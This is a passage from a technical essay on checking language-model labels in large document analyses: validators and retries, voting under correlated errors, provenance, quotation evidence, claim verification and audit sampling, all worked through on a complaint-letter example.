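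Running all 120 on the full corpus would cost about $48,000 at the earlier price of $400 per run. Running them on a random sample of 1,000 letters would cost about $480 and show how much the share of accepted letters varies, though the sample might be too small to compare individual products.

Thomas and colleagues object that the analyst still decides which configurations to include. Someone who wants a certain result can list 20 that support it and leave out the rest. Card also doubts that anyone can define the full set of reasonable configurations. The analyst can reduce both problems by publishing the list before running it and then reporting every result, as Baumann and colleagues suggest. The list still can't cover every possible prompt, but the analyst can no longer drop configurations because they gave unwanted results.

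The analyst can also combine the labels from several configurations. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends this to reduce random error, and advises checking the combined labels against a sample labeled by experts. That check is necessary because configurations can share a bias. If every model tends to label a burning smell as an injury, all 120 configurations may wrongly rank heaters as more dangerous than toasters.

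## Checking model output with further model calls

A second model call can sometimes catch the first one's mistakes. A call used this way is a validator, a rule or further model call that accepts, rejects or repairs an output. A validator costs far less than a human reader, so the manufacturer could run one on every letter. But validators also make mistakes, and may make them on the same letters that the first call got wrong.

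### Rules, reviews and gleaning

Validators written as rules in ordinary code take the least compute. DocETL, by Shankar and colleagues, lets users attach conditions to an operator. If an output fails one of them, the system calls the model again with details of the failure. The manufacturer could require every extracted product name to appear in its catalogue.

Rules can also check arithmetic. Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, extract figures from company filings and check that total assets equal total liabilities plus shareholders' equity. Such a rule always gives the same result for the same figures, but it misses errors that still satisfy it. If the model copies all three figures from last year's column, they still add up. Similarly, "H300" passes the catalogue check even if the letter is about the H200.

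To catch errors like these, the validator has to read the document. DocETL does this in a loop called gleaning, which is especially useful for omissions:

1. The model carries out the instruction on a document.
2. A separate validator call checks the output and describes anything missing or wrong.
3. The first model revises its output, with the earlier exchange still in its prompt.
4. The loop repeats until the validator is satisfied or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

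In Shankar and colleagues' example, a model lists only one of the two officers in a police transcript. The validator flags the omission, and the second attempt includes both.

DocETL's validation agents help choose a pipeline before the full run, so they check only a sample of outputs. For each step, an agent writes its own test question, such as whether a summary includes every instance of misconduct in the document. If the sampled outputs do poorly, the system generates alternative pipelines. The agent rates each pipeline's outputs, then compares the six best in pairs. The pipeline that wins the most comparisons replaces the original step.

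Using model checks to choose a pipeline can work without human labels. On 50 legal contracts, the chosen pipeline split a search for 41 kinds of clause into 21 smaller extraction steps. Measured against experts' labels, its recall was 67% higher than the original single step's. In Russo and colleagues' trials on contracts, however, the choice was sometimes poor. Shankar and colleagues warn that the sample used to make the choice may not represent the whole dataset.

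### The validator's own error rates

A validator that accepts or rejects outputs is a classifier, just like the injury filter. Suppose the manufacturer's extraction step has written 10,000 product names, of which 5% are wrong. The validator catches 80% of the wrong names but also rejects 5% of the correct ones:

| | Validator rejects | Validator accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name is wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
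| Name is correct | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Only 1.1% of the accepted names are wrong, but 54% of the alarms are false. If the manufacturer simply dropped the rejected names, it would lose 475 correct ones. If it asks the model to try again, the result depends on what the model does with them. Let e be the original error rate, d the share of wrong outputs that the validator catches, and a the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If the retry corrects a share f of the rejected wrong outputs and spoils a share b of the rejected correct ones, then

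new error rate = e − e·d·f + (1 − e)·a·b.

Here are three possible outcomes for the 875 rejected names:

| What the retry does | Names corrected | Names spoiled | Wrong names left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 95% right, whatever the first answer was | 380 | 24 | 144 |
| Corrects 50% of the wrong names, spoils 10% of the correct ones | 200 | 48 | 348 |
| Corrects 30% of the wrong names, spoils 30% of the correct ones | 120 | 143 | 523 |

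The first row assumes that the original mistakes were random. But the model will probably make another mistake on a letter with a smudged product name, and a model told that its correct answer was wrong may change it. In the last row, the manufacturer pays for 10,000 checks and 875 retries and ends up with a slightly worse table than it started with.

Validators become less useful as the first model improves. If only 1% of the names were wrong, the same validator would catch 80 of them and reject 495 correct ones, so 86% of its rejections would be false. To break even, a retry's chance of correcting a wrong name would have to be more than six times its chance of spoiling a correct one, compared with 1.2 times at an error rate of 5%.

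Retrying until every output passes also gives the validator more chances to accept an error. Suppose the model misreads a name on every attempt, and the validator has an independent 20% chance of missing the mistake each time. A wrong name then has a 49% chance of passing within three checks.

The manufacturer could also use a validator to look for injury letters its filter missed. The filter rejected 95,260 letters, including 200 that report an injury. A validator with the filter's error rates would flag 160 of those 200, along with 4,753 letters that report no injury, so about 97% of the letters it flagged would be false positives.

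### Experiments with review and retry

In some experiments, reviewing has clearly helped. Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, had a model extract details such as the parties, dates and governing law from contracts. A second model received the same contract and the extracted values, and could correct the values. After this review, agreement with experts' labels rose from 73.3% to 80.5% overall, and from 61.1% to 76.6% on hard cases.

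The grader kept the original value 86.3% of the time and changed the rest. Given the net gain of 7.2 percentage points, it must have corrected at least three values for each one it made wrong. Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one from scratch. But they didn't compare the grader with a second extraction made without seeing the first, which might have achieved some of the same gain.

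They also retried fields that the first attempt had left empty, a step similar to gleaning. This raised F1 from 0.80 to 0.81 with one model and from 0.82 to 0.84 with another. Both models are now old.

Kulkarni and Kulkarni also used older models, and combined several checks on 10,000 company filings. Their validator checked the format of each value, whether related figures were consistent, and whether the filing contained evidence for the value. A value that failed went back for correction up to three times. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this method had an F1 of 0.943, compared with 0.903 for a simple sequence of steps, but cost 2.3 times as much per document.

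The corrections worked poorly on ambiguous text, where the system could switch back and forth between two readings and settle on the less likely one. Ambiguity accounted for 39.3% of the remaining errors, compared with 3.0% for the simple sequence. Part of this increase was inevitable because total errors fell. But if these shares apply to the F1 scores above, errors on ambiguous text rose from roughly 0.3% of values to 2.2%, so the loop seems to have created new errors as well as removing old ones.

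At 100,000 filings a day on fixed hardware, time limits cut the corrections short, and F1 fell to 0.871, the lowest of the four designs in the study.

Rao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What to Format and How*, separated two kinds of check in a system that formats Word documents. If a formatting command crashed, the model received the error message and tried again. Otherwise, the model checked whether the result met the user's request. Across four models, retrying after crashes raised accuracy by 1.4 to 6.1 percentage points on tasks where only crashes had occurred. On tasks where only the model's own check had found a problem, retrying changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.7 points.

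A crash is a reliable sign that something went wrong, but the review depended on what the model had learned about formatting. Rao and colleagues found that the models tended to flag violations in correct documents and then "fix" them.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, looked at what happens when a model repeatedly reviews its own reasoning. They gave eight open models questions in mathematics, science and common sense. If a model judged its answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and started again from there. This worked well when an outside check that knew the right answers told the model which of its answers were wrong. When the models had to judge for themselves, they did more harm than good. Samanta and colleagues also tried combining nine checks in different ways:

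| When the model revises its answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers accepted | Initially correct answers broken | Initially wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check finds an error | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks finds one | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine checks find one | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine checks find one | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

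The last two columns have different denominators, so the net effect depends on the share of first answers that were correct. With a single check, revising lowers accuracy if more than about 36% of the first answers are correct. Requiring all nine checks to agree protects more correct answers but also lets more wrong ones through.

The models also became worse at recognizing correct answers in later rounds. Part of this decline may be a selection effect. Correct answers that are easy to recognize pass in the first round and leave the loop, so those that remain are the ones the model tends to reject.

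Revision broke 51% of the initially correct answers when the model ended up judging its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, and 77% when it ran out of attempts. Samanta and colleagues therefore had the system return to its first answer in both cases, and it then fixed more answers than it broke in nearly every round. The manufacturer could similarly keep the original product name unless a revised one passes review.

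### Why votes help less when errors are shared

Another way to use extra calls is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 97.2% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 99.9% of the time.

Repeated calls to one model don't meet this condition, because some letters are harder for it than others. Suppose a letter describes an injury as a joke, and the model recognizes it as an injury only 30% of the time. A majority of three calls gets it right 22% of the time, and a majority of nine only 10%. Voting makes the final answer more likely to match the model's usual answer for that letter, whether or not that answer is correct.

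Using different models helps if they make different mistakes. Give each vote an error of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let σ² be the variance of this error, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two votes. The average error of n votes then has a variance of

σ²·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n = ρ·σ² + (1 − ρ)·σ² / n.

The second term shrinks as the number of votes grows, but the first stays the same. In terms of variance, n correlated votes are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) independent ones:

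| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 votes | Worth of 9 votes | Worth of unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

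Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when from different companies. An analyst who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

These figures don't apply directly to a yes-or-no filter. Two wrong answers there are always the same, so the relevant measure is how often the models are wrong about the same letters. In a third test, which is closer to document analysis, Kim and colleagues had twenty models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, so even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent votes. The true correlation may be lower, because a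 mistake in the human rating counts as a shared error for every model.

Voting across models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models' errors had been independent, voting at the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%.

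At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the questions rather than the models. Several of the hardest questions were about a document the models never received. Similarly, if a scanner drops the page of a letter that describes an injury, every model asked whether the letter mentions an injury will probably answer "no".

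Shared errors also weaken validators. If the first model and the validator both mistake a burning smell for an injury, the validator confirms the error. Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The model used as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

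### A million steps without an error

Voting can be remarkably effective when errors are nearly independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even for 2025. It works like this:

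1. Each model call chooses a single move. Its prompt contains the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle.
2. The system repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
3. It discards any answer that is too long or has the wrong format, without trying to repair it.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

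1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If a single call gives the right move with probability 0.999, making one call per move would produce about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. If the winning move must lead by three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion, so the chance of finishing without a mistake is 99.9%.

The formula assumes that a second vote on the same move is as likely to be right as the first. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of votes. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. Formatting mistakes often came with confused reasoning, so repairing the format would have let more wrong answers into the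 vote.

MAKER succeeded because the steps were tiny, each had one right answer, and the errors were largely independent. Meyerson and colleagues say the main condition is that the right answer at every step must be likely, and at least as likely as any wrong answer. They also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it.

The injury filter is partly similar, since each call handles one letter and "yes" and "no" votes are easy to count. But a letter may be ambiguous, and a question such as whether it "complains about service" may not have one right answer. Errors also tend to come from the letter's wording, which is the same in every call. If the wording of 1% of the 100,000 letters leads the model to the wrong answer on almost every call, the filter will still get nearly all of those 1,000 letters wrong, however many votes are counted.

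Voting is harder to use with summaries, since two good summaries rarely use the same words. MAKER counts only exact matches as votes for the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could identify equivalent answers, but that model would also make mistakes.

The manufacturer can tolerate scattered mistakes that MAKER had to eliminate, because a misread letter changes the manufacturer's count by only one, whereas a wrong move can ruin the whole solution to the puzzle.

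## Tracing results back to source text

Suppose an executive doubts the manufacturer's count of 4,740 injury letters and asks where the number came from. The answer is the count's provenance, a record of which inputs a result came from and through which steps. For model-based analyses, provenance has three levels:

1. the documents that entered the result, here the letters that the filter accepted
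2. the passage in each document that supports the value, such as a sentence about a night in hospital
3. the model, version, prompt and settings that produced the value

### How a database keeps track of its rows

Ordinary databases can record which documents entered a result. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes an extension that does this for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The extension gives every row an identifier. When a query combines two rows, it links their identifiers with "and" if the result needs both, as in a join, or with "or" if either would be enough.

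In one example, a query on a table of seven employees returns the cities where at least two of them work. Dave, Magdalen and Nancy work in Paris, so the provenance of "Paris" is (Dave and Magdalen) or (Dave and Nancy) or (Magdalen and Nancy). The formula shows that Paris would stay in the result if Dave left. The overhead of tracking provenance is about two to three times the computation needed for the plain query, which is small compared with the computation needed for 100,000 model calls.

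This works because each database operation does something exactly defined with each row, which isn't true of a model call. When a filter returns "yes" for a letter, the database can record which letter the answer belongs to, but not which sentence led to it. With summaries, even the link to single letters is lost. If one call turns 250 letters into notes, the provenance of every note is all 250 letters, and after the notes are merged, the provenance of each sentence in the summary is the whole corpus.

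### Recording the model and the prompt

Software teams already have tools for recording how a result was produced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes MLflow, which logs the settings and results of each run and keeps a register of model versions, and DVC, which identifies the exact contents of every input file.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *TrajectoryDB*, propose going further and storing a record with every judgment a model makes. The record would include the text evaluated, the evidence for the judgment, the model and the criterion. They have outlined this database but not yet built it. One benefit would be finding outdated answers. If the manufacturer decides in June that near misses count as injuries, it could use the records to find which labels came from the old definition and need a new model call. Without the records, a table could mix labels from both definitions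 without anyone noticing.

Such records explain how an answer came about, but they can't show that it is right.

### Passages that reproduce an answer

Finding the supporting passage matters most in long documents. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) work with journalists on a database of police records that covers more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. In one example, the journalists want the names of officers who used force, and GPT-4o-mini finds one name in a 35-page document. To check such answers, the journalists often read the entire document. An engineer on the project wrote a keyword search that cut the review time by a factor of seven, but it missed many relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones.

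An alternative is to ask the model which sentences its answer came from. Lin and colleagues tested this with 500 questions on each of five document collections, then asked each question again using only the sentences the model had named. On average, those sentences reproduced the original answer in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash, though newer models may do better. Selecting the sentences most similar to the question did no better on average than GPT-4o-mini, even when the selected sentences made up 10% of the text.

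They therefore propose a stricter standard. Let L(T, Q) be the answer that model L gives to question Q about text T, and let P be some of the sentences in T. P is verifiable provenance if

L(P, Q) = L(T, Q),

where answers with the same meaning count as equal. P is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer.

A text with n sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections, far too many to test. Removing one sentence at a time is more practical, but on documents of about 9,000 tokens it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. Their system, BLIP, is faster:

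1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question and answer.
2. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the original answer reappears. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a binary search.
3. It removes sentences from the remaining text, starting at the end. After each success it tries to remove twice as many, and after a failure it goes back to one.
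4. It repeats the third step until no sentence can go without changing the answer.

The final passages made up about 3–11% of the text, depending on the collection, and finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question. If the same percentages hold for police records, a journalist would read one to four pages instead of 35. For the manufacturer, tracing all 4,740 accepted letters would cost about $21–27 at the earlier price of $400 per 100,000 letters.

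BLIP's passages always reproduce the answer, but only because the system rejects any that don't. Questions about two sets of tables for which the researchers knew the right rows are a better test of quality. BLIP's selection always included those rows, and 96–100% of the time it included nothing else.

Eight people also rated passages from four documents for usefulness. BLIP's passages averaged 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages from a similarity search. The study didn't measure whether the passages helped anyone catch a wrong answer.

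### When the passage reproduces a mistake

Verifiable provenance identifies text that is enough to make the model give its answer, whether or not the answer is right. If the filter wrongly accepts the letter whose writer jokes that the price was nearly fatal, BLIP will probably return the joke as the provenance. This is still useful, because a person reading the joke can see the mistake immediately.

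A minimal passage can also hide a mistake. For example, the writer of the letter about a cut blames a blender, then blames a broken glass in a postscript. If the filter answers "yes" both to the full letter and to the blender sentence alone, BLIP removes the postscript as unnecessary. The person checking the answer then sees a clear report of a blender injury without the sentence that casts doubt on it. Reading some of the surrounding text, or a few letters in full, would reduce this risk.

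Some passages reproduce the correct answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about a paper's publication year, where one such passage is a reference-list entry for a different paper from the same year. BLIP can search for several separate passages, and searching for five instead of one raised its cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question. A person still has to decide which passages support the answer.

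The method is also less useful for answers that depend on the whole text. For example, the average of the numbers 1 to 5 is 3, and the number 3 alone has the same average, but it doesn't explain the original result. The filter's rejections have the same problem. If a letter reports no injury, almost any sentence from it will reproduce the answer "no", so that sentence can't show that the rest of the letter reports no injury.

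*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) adds that a model may cite a document that supports its answer without having used it. For example, a model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then find a document that agrees. This makes little difference to someone who only wants to check the answer, but it matters more to an analyst studying why the model makes mistakes, because the cited text may not have contributed to them.

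### Quotations as evidence

Having the model quote its evidence with each answer is a way to get a passage with less computation. The manufacturer could require the extraction step to quote the words that name the product. Ordinary code can then check that the quotation appears in the letter, which catches invented quotations with almost no extra computation. But an exact quotation can still be poor evidence. If a customer writes "my old H300 never did this" in a letter about the H200, a model could quote the sentence accurately and still record the wrong heater.

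*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models' quotations support their medical claims. It asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Code checked the quotations against the guidelines, allowing for small formatting differences. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, its judgments agreed well with those of two of the researchers.

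| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that their quotations fully support | Including support found elsewhere in the text the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the gaps came from details in the answers that the quotations didn't include. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found full support for many more claims. The 37.1% figure therefore mostly reflects incomplete quoting rather than invented facts. Telling the models to support every point of a claim helped most of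 them but did not close the gap.

A reader, though, can't tell missing evidence from an invented detail without opening the guideline. Even a fully supported claim may be false, because the guideline itself may be out of date.

The manufacturer's filter has an easier task than these models because "reports an injury" is a single claim. A summary sentence such as "burns are the most common injury, especially among older customers" makes several claims, and some of them are about more letters than a quotation can cover.

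### What it takes to prove a claim about the whole corpus

Lee, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *EVERGREEN*, present a system that checks claims in summaries of many documents. They sort the claims by their logical form, which determines how much evidence each one needs. For the 100,000 complaint letters, it works out like this:

| Claim | Enough to prove it | Enough to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some letters report burns | One letter that does | All 100,000 letters |
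| Every letter names a product | All 100,000 letters | One letter that doesn't |
| No letter reports a fire | All 100,000 letters | One letter that does |
| At least 50 letters report burns | 50 letters that do | 99,951 letters that don't |
| Most letters complain about delivery | 50,001 letters that do | 50,000 letters that don't |
| The H200 has the most injury letters | The counts for every product | The H200's count and a larger one |

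Claims can also be nested, as in "every product has at least two complaints about delivery".

A single quotation is therefore good evidence for a claim about "some" letters and against a claim about "all" or "none", but it is almost no evidence for a claim about "most". Ten quoted letters about late delivery could come from a corpus with 10 such letters or 100,000, because whoever chose them was looking for letters about late delivery. To support "most" or "none", the analyst needs evidence about the letters that nobody quoted, including an estimate of how many matches the filter missed.

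### Turning claims into queries

Evergreen checks a summary in four steps:

1. A model splits the summary into separate claims and replaces words such as "it" or "they" with names.
2. A model translates each claim into a query made of semantic operators and ordinary database operations.
3. The system runs the query on the original documents.
4. It returns a verdict, along with the documents that justify it.

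One test claim is that every McDonald's location in a set of reviews has multiple complaints about poor service. The query has a model label each review, one at a time, as complaining about poor service or not. Ordinary code then counts the complaints for each location and checks that every count is at least two.

Vague words need a definition before testing, so Lee and colleagues counted a criticism as "common" if it appeared in at least 10% of reviews.

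Evergreen saves money by stopping its reading once the verdict is certain. If c of the first s documents match, the final count for all n documents is between c and c + (n − s). To check the claim that at least 50 letters report burns, the system can stop at the fiftieth match, or when too few letters remain to reach 50. For claims that need only a few matches, it first reads the documents most likely to match.

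For most other claims, it reads documents in random order and keeps an interval [Lₛ, Uₛ] for the true share of matches μ. The interval satisfies

Pr(μ lies in [Lₛ, Uₛ] for every s) ≥ 1 − α.

This confidence interval stays valid however often the system checks it, so the system can stop as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, such as 50% for "most". An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so checking it after every document to decide when to stop would raise the risk of error.

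A "none" claim is harder to establish from a sample. In the tests, Evergreen accepted "all" and "none" claims once it was 95% confident that they held for at least 95% of documents. "No letter reports an injury" holds for 98% of the manufacturer's letters, so Evergreen could accept it even though 2,000 letters contradict it. Evergreen would reject the claim if it found an injury letter before accepting it, but a random sample of 100 letters has about a 13% chance of containing none.

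Reading every document, by contrast, can turn up false counterexamples. One test used the true claim that a restaurant's reviews didn't mention any vegan options. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Evergreen got this right from a sample but wrong when it read all the reviews, because the model wrongly flagged one as a counterexample. The manufacturer's filter would produce about 3,000 false counterexamples in a corpus without any injuries. But Evergreen cites the document behind a rejection, so a person can check it.

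### How well Evergreen worked

Lee and colleagues tested 32 claims, half of them true, on six sets of restaurant reviews and customer-support conversations, with about 1,200 to 3,200 records each. The F1 scores below measure how well each method detected the false claims:

| Method | Model | F1 | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with as many records as fit | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | $0.95 |
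| An agent that searches the records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | $2.84 |
| A model that writes its own programs and calls other models | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | $1.29 |
| Evergreen without shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $15.88 |
| Evergreen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $5.05 |
| Evergreen | Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | $0.18 |

The shortcuts cut the cost by a factor of 3.1 without lowering the score. With Claude Opus 4.6, Evergreen caught all 16 false claims but also rejected two true ones. Close rankings and exact counts remained difficult because a few wrong labels can change either. The single prompt failed partly because the records didn't fit into a 200,000-token window. Four of the six datasets would fit into the million-token windows of newer models, so a single prompt might now do better.

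When Evergreen used Claude Opus 4.6, 94% of its citations were correct, meaning that its label for the cited record matched the reference label. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 82% were correct.

The reference labels came from a majority vote of three other models, because checking a claim about "most" reviews by hand could mean reading more than a thousand of them. One of the researchers made 104 of these decisions without seeing the vote and agreed with it 98% of the time. This is reassuring for claims with a clear margin, but less so for exact counts. One claim treated as true was that 776 customers had complained about drivers' behavior, in a set of 2,687 conversations. If 2% of the labels were wrong, about 54 conversations would be mislabeled, and the true number could easily differ from 776.

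## Checking a sample by hand and correcting the estimate

An audit sample is a set of items drawn at random, with known probabilities, for a person to check. Suppose a person reads 300 randomly chosen letters and agrees with the filter on every one. If the filter were wrong on a share e of all letters, the chance of this would be

(1 − e)³⁰⁰.

At e = 1% the chance is just under 5%, so the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. For n letters without an error, the limit is roughly 3/n. But 1% of 100,000 letters is 1,000 errors, and all of them could be missed injury letters, which would be half the true total. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 letters without an error.

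The limit barely depends on the size of the corpus, unless the sample is a large part of it. If the 300 letters came from a batch of only 1,000, the batch could contain at most 8 errors, compared with the 10 that the formula gives.

The analyst has to check the filter on letters that weren't used to develop its prompt. If the analyst rewrites the prompt to fix the mistakes in these 300 letters, the new filter will probably do better on them than on the rest, so it needs a fresh sample.

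### Accepted and rejected letters

The manufacturer's filter makes 3,140 mistakes. A random sample of 300 letters would include about nine of them, nearly all false alarms. Checking separate samples of accepted and rejected letters gives more information about the filter's errors.

Reading a sample of 200 accepted letters takes a few hours, and about 76 of them will report an injury. This puts the filter's precision between about 32% and 45%, with 95% confidence, so only about 1,500 to 2,100 of the 4,740 accepted letters are real injury reports.

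Missed letters are much harder to find. The filter rejected 95,260 letters, 200 of which report an injury, so a sample of 500 rejected letters contains about one of them on average and has a 35% chance of containing none. If the reader finds one, the best estimate is about 190 missed letters, but the true number could be as high as 900. Even if the manufacturer knew that 1,800 of the accepted letters did report an injury, it could conclude only that recall is at least 67%. To estimate the number of missed letters to within about 30%, the reader would need to find about 40 of them, which would take reading about 19,000 rejected letters.

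### Sampling by model score

Stratified sampling reduces this work by dividing the letters into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately. Suppose the filter also scores each letter, and 5,000 of the rejected letters scored just below the cutoff. These 5,000 contain 190 of the 200 missed letters, and the other 90,260 contain 10. The reader checks 250 letters from each group, multiplies the share of injury letters in each sample by the size of its group, and adds the two results to estimate the total number missed.

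The estimate of 200 missed letters has a standard error of about 195 if 500 letters are drawn from all the rejected ones together, and about 85 if 250 are drawn from each group. Reaching 85 without separating the groups would take about 2,600 letters. The low-scoring group still needs a sample because the score may be wrong about some letters. Each injury letter found in that sample adds 361 to the estimate.

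Pinterest uses a finer version of this method for its daily estimates. Dobi and colleagues sample items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, adding a small constant to the score so that every item can be selected. They then divide each sampled item's contribution by its probability of selection. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

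Very uneven weights can cancel the benefit. If item i has weight aᵢ, the sample is worth about

(Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ²

equally weighted items. A sample of 100 items in which one has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1 is worth only about four.

### SemReuse, a system that audits its own shortcuts

Tran-Truong and colleagues use an audit to make a shortcut safe. Their system, SemReuse, saves model calls by reusing the results of earlier filters. If a filter for "sports" has already run, a new filter for "baseball" can provisionally reject every document that the first one rejected. Such inferences are sometimes wrong, so SemReuse checks them:

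1. It divides the documents into provisionally accepted, provisionally rejected and undecided ones, and the model reads all the undecided ones.
2. The model reads random samples of the other two groups, and the system corrects any mistakes it finds.
3. From the samples, the system calculates how many matches the accepted documents must contain and how many the rejected ones could still hide.
4. If the resulting limit on recall is below the user's target, the model reads more of the rejected documents, and in the worst case all of them.

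The limits in the third step are exact for a finite set of documents. Suppose M documents contain an unknown number T of matches, and a sample of m documents contains k. The upper limit is the largest T for which the chance of drawing k or fewer matches is still at least δ, the accepted risk of error. Then

recall ≥ (F + E) / (F + E + H),

where F is the number of confirmed matches in the result, E is the minimum number of further matches among the accepted documents that nobody has checked, and H is the maximum number still hidden among the rejected ones. If a person read all 4,740 accepted complaint letters, confirmed 1,800, and found no injuries in 500 rejected letters, H would be about 570 and recall would be at least 76%.

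The sample size needed to check the accepted documents doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. On a set of news articles, the whole audit took about 29 model calls per query, whether there were 8,000 articles or 120,000. Across all tests where the same question about a document always got the same answer, three of 29,730 limits on recall were wrong, far fewer than the 5% allowed.

With Llama-3.1-8B on 47 filters, finding mistakes through the audit took 8.5% of the calls that a full run would need, and repairing them through extra reading took another 33%, which left almost no savings. Without the audit, the system needed only half the calls, but recall fell to 0.69.

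SemReuse uses the model itself to check samples, so its limits describe how closely the result matches the model's own answers. If people checked the samples instead, the same mathematics would give limits relative to human judgment. The limits apply to one filter at a time, not to a chain of filters.

### Correcting the count with recall and specificity

The manufacturer can also use labeled letters to correct its count. The oldest of the common methods, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, reverses the formula for the expected count:

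1. People label a set of letters, and the analyst calculates the filter's recall r and specificity s on them.
2. The analyst takes the share q of the whole corpus that the filter accepted.
3. The corrected share is p = (q + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

For the complaint letters, this is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174 / 0.87 = 0.02, exactly the true 2%.

But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If people estimate it from the labeled letters as 0.98 instead of 0.97, the corrected share is 3.1%. At 0.96 the share is 0.9%, and at 0.95 it is negative. Recall matters much less. Misjudging it by ten points, as 0.80, would give a corrected share of 2.3%. To know the specificity to within one point, people would have to label about 1,100 ordinary letters.

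Lee and colleagues, who study models that grade answers, give a confidence interval for this method. Its width depends mainly on

(1 − p)²·s(1 − s)/m₀ + p²·r(1 − r)/m₁,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of ordinary and injury letters that people labeled. When injuries are rare, the first term is usually much larger, so it's best to spend most of the labels on ordinary letters. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind and using the results to divide the rest.

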